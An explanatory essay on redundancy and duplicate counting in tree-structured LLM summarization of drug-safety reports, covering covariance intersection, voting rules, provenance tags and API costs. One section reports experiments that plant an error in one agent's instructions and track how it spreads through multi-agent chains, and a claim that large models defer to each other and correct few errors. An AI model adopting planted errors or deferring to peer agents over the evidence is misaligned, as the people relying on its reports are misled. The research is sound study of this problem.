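Engineers who combine estimates from several sensors have the same problem. When information enters the calculation more than once, the result looks more certain than it is. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues call this "data incest" in *Decentralized Data Fusion*.

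*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with two unbiased estimates of the same quantity, each with a variance (average squared error) of 1. If their errors are independent, averaging the estimates cuts the variance to 0.5. If the second estimate is a copy of the first, the average equals the first estimate, so the variance is still 1. In general, the variance of the average is (1 + c)/2, where c is the correlation between the errors.

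Passing estimates back and forth makes the overconfidence grow. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two estimators that take turns sending each other their current estimate and treat each one received as new evidence. If both start with a variance of 1, the claimed variance falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/8, and reaches 1/144 after ten exchanges, although the two original measurements only justify a variance of 1/2. A plain tree has no such loops. But if every summary draws on three summaries from the level below, as in the broadcasting networks, 3⁵ = 243 paths lead to a summary five levels up. A program that added up the counts at each level could count one case 243 times.

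Julier and Uhlmann introduced a remedy called covariance intersection in 1997. It combines two estimates when nobody knows how strongly their errors are correlated. For estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, the user picks a weight ω between 0 and 1 and calculates

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P × [ω × x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) × x₂/P₂]

The usual formula for independent estimates adds 1/P₁ and 1/P₂ in full. Covariance intersection first multiplies them by weights ω and 1 − ω, so two estimates with a variance of 1 produce a combined variance of 1, whatever ω is. Noack, Sijs and colleagues describe the property that makes such rules useful, which engineers call consistency. It means that the stated variance is never smaller than the real one.

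This caution has a drawback. Suppose three reports estimate the same quantity, with independent errors of variance 1. One branch averages reports 1 and 2, and another averages reports 2 and 3, so each average has a variance of 0.5.

| How the merge combines the branches | Variance it claims | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|
| As if they were independent | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Covariance intersection, ω = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
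| Counting report 2 once | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Counting report 2 once is best, but the merge can do this only if its input shows that both branches used the report. Forsling and colleagues say that keeping track of shared information in a sensor network is usually cumbersome and can be impossible. It is easier for the office because every report has a number.

For a single quantity, covariance intersection never gives a lower variance than the better of the two estimates. It can still help when each branch is more precise about a different quantity. Suppose one branch estimates the rate of headaches with a variance of 1 and the rate of liver problems with a variance of 4, and the other branch has the reverse. With ω at 0.5, both combined estimates have a variance of 1.6, compared with 0.8 if the branches were known to be independent.

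The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, where possible, sensors exchange only what is new in their measurements, which overlaps less than their full estimates. It also recommends checking the claimed uncertainty against actual errors.

Leaf summaries don't come with variances, so the office can't use the formula on them directly, but it can use the reasoning. If three leaf summaries each mention one liver failure, there was at least one case and at most three. Assuming there was only one avoids false certainty, but would hide two cases if three different patients had liver failure.

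### When copies crowd out other evidence

Even if nobody miscounts them, copies can do harm by taking up space, which is called crowding. If the root summary uses 15 tokens for each of three mentions of R, they fill 45 of its 300 tokens.

Crowding is a known problem in search systems that cut documents into overlapping chunks. Agaram Sundar and Morabia (2026) explain in *Self-Conditioned Positional HNSW for Overlap-Aware Retrieval in Chunked-Document RAG Systems* that neighbouring chunks share much of their text, so a search often returns several of them and wastes space in the prompt. They propose skipping any chunk too close in the document to one already chosen, but have not yet compared this with ordinary search in a controlled test.

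Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, measured the effect of copies using 7,405 questions that each need two passages from different articles. For each question, software picked the five most similar passages from about 100 candidates. The researchers then added copies with the sentences in a different order, while keeping the number of candidates fixed. With the most copies, the five picks included 52.7% of the needed passages, down from 79.0%, and the effective number of distinct texts among the five fell from about 3.1 to 1.2.

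Coverage had already fallen to 71.4% when only 0.3% of all pairs of candidates were near-duplicates. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer fell from 50.8% without copies to 41.7% with the most copies.

This test was deliberately harsh, because half of the copies came from the passages needed to answer the question. In a more natural version, the researchers cut passages into overlapping windows, and coverage fell by at most 4.0 points across six sets of questions.

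Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, found a possible benefit of repetition. They built questions from four collections of documents and measured two things in each: how many facts also appeared in another passage, and how similar the passages were on average. They then checked how often the ten passages returned by a search included everything needed for the answer. These are the results for their largest search model, Qwen3-8B:

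| Collection | Facts repeated elsewhere | Average similarity | Searches that found everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company financial reports | 63.2% | 35.1% | 47.4% |
| Patents | 49.7% | 29.0% | 63.1% |
| US federal law | 25.1% | 40.7% | 41.5% |
| Wikipedia | 1.4% | 8.8% | 88.7% |

Searches failed more often in collections with more similar passages, but the failure rate did not consistently rise with the number of repeated facts. The legal texts repeated the fewest facts of the three specialized collections and had the worst results. Cho and Lee suggest that similar passages interfere with the search, while repeated facts give it other ways to reach the evidence.

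Four collections are too few to separate these effects, and they also differ in subject and writing style. The scoring also favors repetition, because any passage with the right fact counts as a success. Cho and Lee found signs of crowding in the financial reports, where the success rate fell from 90.1% for questions that needed one fact to 8.5% for those that needed four. They think this happened because the search kept returning the same facts.

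The two studies are compatible if copies help when any one of them is enough and do harm when the reader needs several different pieces of evidence. One copy of R is enough. But the reader needs several of the ten mentions of dark urine, and three copies of one mention could take the space of two others.

### One mention or two?

The office must also decide how many routes have to mention an event before the root summary includes it. Suppose a route wrongly finds a liver failure in 1% of harmless reports, and routes make mistakes independently. Let f be this false-alarm rate and p the probability that a route detects R. With three routes,

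any-of-three detects R with probability 1 − (1 − p)³

two-of-three detects R with probability 3p² − 2p³

Replacing p with f gives the false-alarm rate under each rule. The table shows the expected number of false alarms in 400 harmless reports and the probability of finding R.

| Rule | False alarms | Finds R if p = 0.6 | Finds R if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route | 4 | 60% | 40% |
| Any of three | 11.9 | 93.6% | 78.4% |
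| Two of three | 0.12 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| All three | 0.0004 | 21.6% | 6.4% |

Two-of-three voting seems to improve on a single route in both respects when p is 0.6, but it helps detection only when p is above 0.5. At 0.4 it finds R less often than a single route does, so voting makes the reports that most need protection more likely to be missed.

The share of alarms that are genuine also changes. If p is 0.6 and R is the only real case, it is about 7% under any-of-three, 13% with one route and 84% under two-of-three. A reader who sees a dozen false alarms in each summary may stop opening the reports.

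Voting removes far fewer false alarms if routes tend to make the same mistake. For example, the sentence "we ruled out liver failure" might mislead all three leaf calls in the same way. With a correlation of 0.5 in the common-outcome formula used for misses, two-of-three voting gives about 2.1 false alarms instead of 0.12.

Staff can avoid much of this trade-off by opening the report behind each mention. Under any-of-three, they would open about 13 reports. If they dismiss nine in ten false alarms and keep R 95% of the time when it is mentioned, the office is left with 1.2 false alarms and still finds R 89% of the time (for p = 0.6).

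### Does repetition spread errors between models?

A false alarm that reaches several summaries may be harder to stop than one that appears once. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted a traceable error in the instructions of the first agent in several multi-agent systems and measured what share of the agents adopted it. In systems arranged as a chain, the error moved along step by step. Their model of the process includes the effect of repeated exposure:

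probability of adopting the error = 1 − the product of the probabilities of rejecting each exposure

If a model rejects a false statement 80% of the time, it has a 20% chance of adopting the error after one exposure and a 49% chance after three. This calculation treats each exposure as independent, so the effect would be smaller in a merge that recognized the statements as copies.

A stronger model may not solve the problem. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models defer to one another more because they write more persuasive explanations. It reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. In the medicine tree, the leaf calls don't see each other's output, so this deference could begin only at a merge.

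Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, report much larger numbers. They compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and programming. Errors were "amplified" 17.2 times in teams of independent agents and 4.4 times in teams with a central coordinator. The first figure is easy to misread as meaning that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers.

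Kim and colleagues' figures measure the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, which they estimate from the text in the agents' logs, not how often the results are wrong. For wrong results, they divide the team's failure rate by the single agent's and get about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column here applies the same calculation to their average success rates, which gives slightly lower values.

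| Arrangement | Amplification in the logs | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Agents that debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |

A single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so no team could have failed 17.2 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent if the agents work on separate parts of a task, they make errors independently, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. Kim and colleagues' independent teams had three agents, so under those assumptions they would fail at most three times as often as one agent.

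Even the 18% increase in failures may not come from spreading errors. Each team had the same total budget as the single agent, so each member could do less work. The independent agents' outputs were also joined without any comparison or vote.

In the same study, Kim and colleagues reported a result more relevant to R, the rate at which agents failed to use something already established that they needed for the current step. This rate was 15.8 to 25.2% for the baseline, 24.1% for independent agents and 8.3% with a central coordinator. A merge that compares its inputs may therefore lose fewer facts than one that only joins them. But the coordinator could give its agents further work over several rounds, which a merge in a plain tree can't do.

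None of these experiments shows how often a summarizing model counts copies of one report as separate cases. The planted-report experiment could measure this by placing the same report in one batch or three and checking how many liver failures the root summary reports. It should include leaf summaries that describe the event in different words, such as "liver failure" and "acute hepatic failure", because three leaf calls are unlikely to use identical wording. Brouillette and colleagues say they did not test paraphrased copies.

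### Tags and duplicate removal

Provenance tags can prevent double counting. If R is report 217, each leaf call attaches that number to its statement about the liver failure. Before a merge, software groups statements that have the same tag and describe the same event, keeps the most detailed statement in each group, and counts distinct report numbers instead of mentions. Three mentions of report 217 then count as one case, while mentions of reports 217, 305 and 388 count as three. The software should keep the full lists of numbers in a separate file, because the tags for 80 headache reports could fill most of a 300-token summary.

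A merge can lose these tags. If each of R's three mentions independently lost its tag one time in three, about the rate at which Morrissey's *ReadingMachine* lost citations, at least one tag would survive 96% of the time, so staff could usually still find the report. But all three would survive only 30% of the time, so a program that counted every untagged mention as a new case would often overcount. Marking untagged mentions as possible duplicates until someone checks them would be safer.

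Wrong tags create false cases. If one leaf call attributes R's liver failure to report 218, the merge counts two patients instead of one. If 2% of tags are wrong, three mentions of R would produce such an error about 6% of the time. A wrong tag can also hide R. If the only surviving mention points to report 218, staff will find no liver failure there and may dismiss the alarm.

Even correct tags identify documents, not patients. If a doctor and a hospital both report the same liver failure, the two reports have different numbers and count as two cases. To find out that both reports describe one person, the office would need to compare details such as the patient's age, the dates and the dose.

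Software can also remove duplicates without tags, by comparing the texts. Brouillette and colleagues tested a common method that picks passages one at a time and marks down any that resemble those already picked. They also tested a rule that applies this method only when the most similar passages contain too few distinct texts for the question. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3.8-27B's answers that exactly matched the reference.

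| How the software picked passages | No added copies | Most copies |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the question | 50.8 | 41.7 |
| Always avoiding repeats | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| Avoiding repeats only when needed | 50.8 | 47.8 |

Always avoiding repeats helped when there were many copies but hurt when there were none, because it replaced useful passages with less relevant ones. The selective rule avoided that loss, but in this test it used the known number of passages each question needed. An open-ended summary has no such number, and Brouillette and colleagues did not test summarization.

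Comparing texts is especially risky for the claim-outlier R, because embeddings may not separate opposed claims and the software could discard R's result as a repeat of the 99 normal ones. Cho and Lee find repeated facts more carefully, using embeddings to pick out possible matches and then a language model to judge whether the two statements are factually equivalent. This should keep R apart from the normal results, but it could merge statements about two different patients if both say only "one patient had confirmed liver failure". Either statement is enough to answer a question, but treating them as duplicates loses a patient when counting cases. The office should merge two statements automatically only if they describe the same event and have the same report number.

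## What does redundancy cost in computation, and what else could the money buy?

The office pays for each extra copy of a report twice, first when a leaf call reads the copy and again when the merge reads the extra leaf summary. In the medicine tree, with r routes for every report,

tokens read = r × 400,000 + r × 6,000

tokens written = r × 6,000 + 300

Only the 300-token root summary stays the same length, so three routes cost almost exactly three times as much as one.

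Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. At those prices, one route costs $1.75 and three cost $5.24, not counting instructions or any reasoning the model writes before its summary. An office that ran the tree every day would pay about $640 a year for one route and $1,900 for three.

Claude Haiku 5.5 is cheaper, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for short prompts, so five routes through it cost 22 cents. If Haiku missed R 60% of the time and Opus missed it 40% of the time, five independent Haiku routes would all miss R 8% of the time. But if their misses had a correlation of 0.80, the figure Chen found for one model's repeated answers, the common-outcome formula implies that all five would miss R 50% of the time, compared with 40% for a single route through Opus.

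### Discounts, caching and delay

Anthropic's batch processing halves the price of calls whose results can wait, which lowers the cost of three routes through Opus to $2.62. "Batch" here does not refer to which reports share a prompt.

Prompt caching lowers the price of input text that the model has recently processed. The service stores the processed text, and a later call that begins with exactly the same text can reuse it. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reusing it on Opus 5.5 costs a twentieth of the normal price. By default, stored text expires after five minutes without use.

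Shuffling keeps the office from reusing cached reports, because the cached text must match the new prompt from the beginning. If two batches begin with different reports, the office pays full price for everything from the first report onward, even if R is in both. It can reuse only the instructions, provided they come first and are at least 512 tokens long.

Caching does help if the office sends the same batch three times with a different instruction at the end, such as one for the main themes and one for the most serious event. Reading all 20 batches three times would then cost $2.16 instead of $4.80. But R would have the same neighbours in the same order each time, so a claim outlier would lose the benefit of having different neighbours.

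Redundancy need not make the office wait much longer, because leaf calls don't depend on one another. If the account's rate limits allow it, 60 calls can run in about the same time as 20. However, other calls can reuse stored text only after the first response starts, so three calls sent at the same moment can't share it.

A merge can't start until its inputs are ready, so adding 60 leaf summaries one at a time to a running summary takes 59 consecutive calls. Merging pairs in parallel, as Guo and colleagues do, takes six rounds.

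### Extra routes for a tenth of the reports

The office could save most of the extra cost by copying only reports that look unusual or serious. If it flags a share f of the reports and gives those r routes, the leaf calls read

400,000 × [1 + f × (r − 1)]

tokens. Flagging 10% of the reports and giving each two extra routes multiplies the leaf bill by 1.2. The whole tree then costs $2.10, plus the cost of flagging. Having Haiku read every report once would add about 4 cents. Having Opus do it would add $1.60, more than four times the cost of the extra routes themselves.

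An outlier that the flagging step misses gains nothing. Let s be the probability that this step catches R. If routes are independent,

probability that all routes miss = s × m³ + (1 − s) × m

With m at 0.4 and s at 0.8, R is lost before the root 13% of the time, compared with 6.4% when every report gets three routes. Adding more routes for flagged reports can't reduce the loss rate below 8%. The true rate may be higher, because dry wording that causes the flagging model to miss a report could also cause the leaf call to omit it. Most of the extra routes would then go to reports that would have survived without them.

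Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preview-Guided Memory*, measured a similar trade-off in question answering. Their system first writes a short preview of every chunk of a long text, without seeing the question. A trained selector then uses the question and the previews to choose chunks, and a model reads those chunks in full while updating a short memory. The cost is roughly

chunks × cost of a preview + pages of previews × cost of scoring a page + chosen chunks × cost of a full reading

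The tests used texts of 28,000 to 896,000 tokens, with 128 questions at each length that required connecting several facts. Reading only the chosen chunks in full used 44% fewer tokens than reading every chunk in full after the previews, and gave 78.8% correct answers compared with 75.0%. Reading only the chosen chunks still used 29% more tokens than MemAgent, which reads every chunk once without previews and scored 75.8%.

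The gain depended on which text was selected. At 112,000 tokens, the selector chose about 46% of the text and the system answered 81% of the questions correctly. With a random selection of about the same size, it answered 44% correctly. Liang and colleagues audited 135 wrong answers and traced 63 to a particular stage: 8 to the selection step, 22 to memory updates and 33 to the final answer.

The drug-safety office would probably flag less accurately than Liang and colleagues, who trained their selector on examples that marked the passages containing the evidence and gave it a question for each text. A preview of R that mentioned "side effects after two weeks of treatment" would be unlikely to lead a selector to choose R.

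### A test in which overlap lowered the score

Overlapping batches are an easy way to add routes, but Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in a Single Vector*, found that overlap can take more computation and work less well. They tested document embeddings, not summaries. They split each document into chunks of 1,024 tokens, embedded each chunk, and averaged the embeddings into one per document, then measured how well a search found the right document.

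Without overlap, the average score over eight measures was 81.92 and the tests took 43 minutes. With 256 tokens of overlap between neighbouring chunks, the score fell to 70.79, largely because the search found only 46.7% of the long documents that contained a hidden passkey, down from 90.0%. With 512 tokens of overlap, the score recovered to 80.78, but the tests took 80 minutes, nearly twice as long as without overlap, because almost all of the text appears in two chunks at that setting.

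Lyu and colleagues don't explain the drop, but uneven weighting may have contributed. With 256 tokens of overlap, about a third of the text was in two chunks and the rest in one, so a passkey in only one chunk had a smaller share of the average. But on the two hidden-fact tasks with long documents, scores rose from 90.0% with no overlap to 94.0% with 512 tokens of overlap, and from 74.0% to 79.3%.

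Overlap also helped in another set of search tests with 256-token chunks, though the best amount varied by collection. On one news collection, an overlap of 32 tokens raised the score from 39.0 to 42.3, while 128 tokens lowered it slightly. On the other two collections, 128 tokens worked best. An office should therefore test its chosen overlap before paying for it. These scores don't predict how overlap would affect R, because a summary, unlike an average, can omit a passage entirely.

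### What else could $5.24 buy?

The table lists the cost of several alternatives for the 400 reports on Opus 5.5, excluding instructions and discounts. I assume that extraction produces 100 tokens of claims per report and that a check produces 10.

| Arrangement | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route, batches of 20 | 406,000 | 6,300 | $1.75 |
| Three routes for every report | 1,218,000 | 18,300 | $5.24 |
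| Two extra routes for 40 reports, without flagging | 487,200 | 7,500 | $2.10 |
| One route, batches of five | 424,000 | 24,300 | $2.18 |
| Extract claims from each report, then summarize them all | 440,000 | 40,300 | $2.57 |
| One route, then check each report against the root summary | 926,000 | 10,300 | $3.91 |
| All reports in one call | 400,000 | 300 | $1.61 |

Smaller batches add little computation because each report is still read only once. With batches of five, R shares a summary with four other reports instead of 19. But the merge becomes harder, because it has to condense 24,000 tokens instead of 6,000 into 300.

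Extracting claims first avoids the competition in the leaf calls altogether. It requires 400 calls, and each repeats the instructions, so they add more to the cost. At 600 tokens per call, they would add 96 cents, or about 5 cents with caching. The cost also depends on how many things the office looks for separately. When Dou and colleagues extracted 26 kinds of information from legal files, two of their methods went through the files once for each kind. An agent that searched the files and read selected parts used 2.8 million tokens, 59% fewer than reading chunk by chunk with the same model. It scored higher overall (43.5 against 38.8) but found less of the information in the files. For R, reading everything may be worth the extra tokens.

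Checking reports against the root summary can catch losses at every level. The office gives a model one report and the finished summary, and asks whether the report describes a serious event that the summary omits. The model therefore reads R without neighbouring reports that could draw attention away from it. If the answer is yes, software can add the event and its report number to the end of the summary.

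In the earlier example, the whole tree lost R 46% of the time with one route, 16% with three independent routes and 31% with three correlated ones. A check on the single-route tree would have to catch about two thirds of its losses to do as well as three independent routes, or a third to do as well as three correlated ones. The check would cost $1.33 less than three routes.

Those catch rates are what the check would need to break even. It may not reach them, because a model that misses dryly worded evidence in a leaf call may miss it again in the check. A vague instruction could also produce far too many alarms, as Morrissey's strict check for omitted claims did, but asking only about serious events should keep the list short.

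### One long reading or many short ones?

Price alone doesn't settle whether to use the tree or read all 400 reports in a single call, because the cheaper option depends on the model. On Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges the same rate for prompts of any length up to a million tokens, so the single call costs 14 cents less than the tree. On Haiku 5.5, prompts above 100,000 tokens cost five times as much per token, and the single call costs 20 cents while the tree costs 4 cents.

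*Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (Pratapa and Mitamura, 2025) compared summarization methods on three datasets whose averages ranged from 76 to 186 documents per summary. One method put the whole collection in a single prompt. The hierarchical method summarized each document separately and then merged the summaries, while the incremental method updated a running summary one document at a time. The retrieval method summarized only the most relevant documents, up to 32,000 tokens. Every method started from the same input, cut to 128,000 tokens where necessary.

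They scored each summary by how well its individual facts matched those in a reference summary. These are the scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model they tested:

| Method | Answers to a query (100 documents) | Background to news events (186) | Current events (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 31.1 | 16.1 | 31.1 |
| Hierarchical | 17.3 | 14.7 | 27.1 |
| Incremental | 19.7 | 11.1 | 24.2 |
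| Retrieval | 36.3 | 15.7 | 30.5 |

The tree did worse than a single prompt on all three sets, by a wide margin on the first. Pratapa also compared summaries that the smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote for 62 of the queries, without knowing which method produced each one, and rated the hierarchical summary worst for 44 of them.

The leaf calls were probably not the main problem, since each received a single document. Pratapa and Mitamura found that the best intermediate summary usually covered more of the reference facts than the final one, and often more than the single-prompt summary. This comparison is biased toward the intermediate stage, because they scored many summaries and picked the best. But they also saw the hierarchical summaries become more abstract at each level and lose names and numbers. Letting each merge read up to 32,000 tokens instead of about 4,000 barely helped. For R, these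 results support spending money on a check or a bypass rather than on smaller batches alone.

The reference summaries cover what matters most in a collection, so a method could score well and still omit a lone report. The models are also from 2024, and tests of newer models mostly measure question answering instead of summarization. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) stored long inputs as files and let Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol search and read parts of them. Across seven sets of tasks, this changed accuracy by −0.4 to +40 percentage points compared with putting the full input in the prompt. Some inputs exceeded Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window, which may account for part of the largest gains.

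Belcak and colleagues estimate that selective reading was at least 4.4 times cheaper. Part of that saving comes from avoiding the extra cost of running a model with a long context, which a flat price per token doesn't reflect. On three open-weight models, generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

Whether selective reading works depends on where the evidence is. In *Periscope* (2026), a system that chose 9,000 tokens to read answered 41.9% of the questions in a long-document test, matching the best long-window setting. It did at least as well when the evidence was in one place, but worse when the evidence was spread across documents. Selective reading is therefore likely to suit R's liver failure, which is in one place, better than the ten scattered mentions of dark urine.

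*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human and language-model summaries of scientific papers. The human summaries' lead in informativeness grew from 0.18 points on the shortest third of the papers to 0.54 on the longest third. Each summary covered a single paper, so the result doesn't show whether a tree would have done better, but it gives a reason not to rely on one open-ended summary of a long input.

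The office could combine a long reading with specific questions. Storing all 400 reports in the cache costs $2.00 on Opus 5.5, and each further question about them costs 8 cents plus the answer. Twenty questions with 300-token answers would cost $3.64, less than the cost of three routes. The office could ask separately about liver damage, kidney damage, and any serious event that only one report describes. The last question would be the best one for finding R if nobody at the office had thought to ask about the liver.
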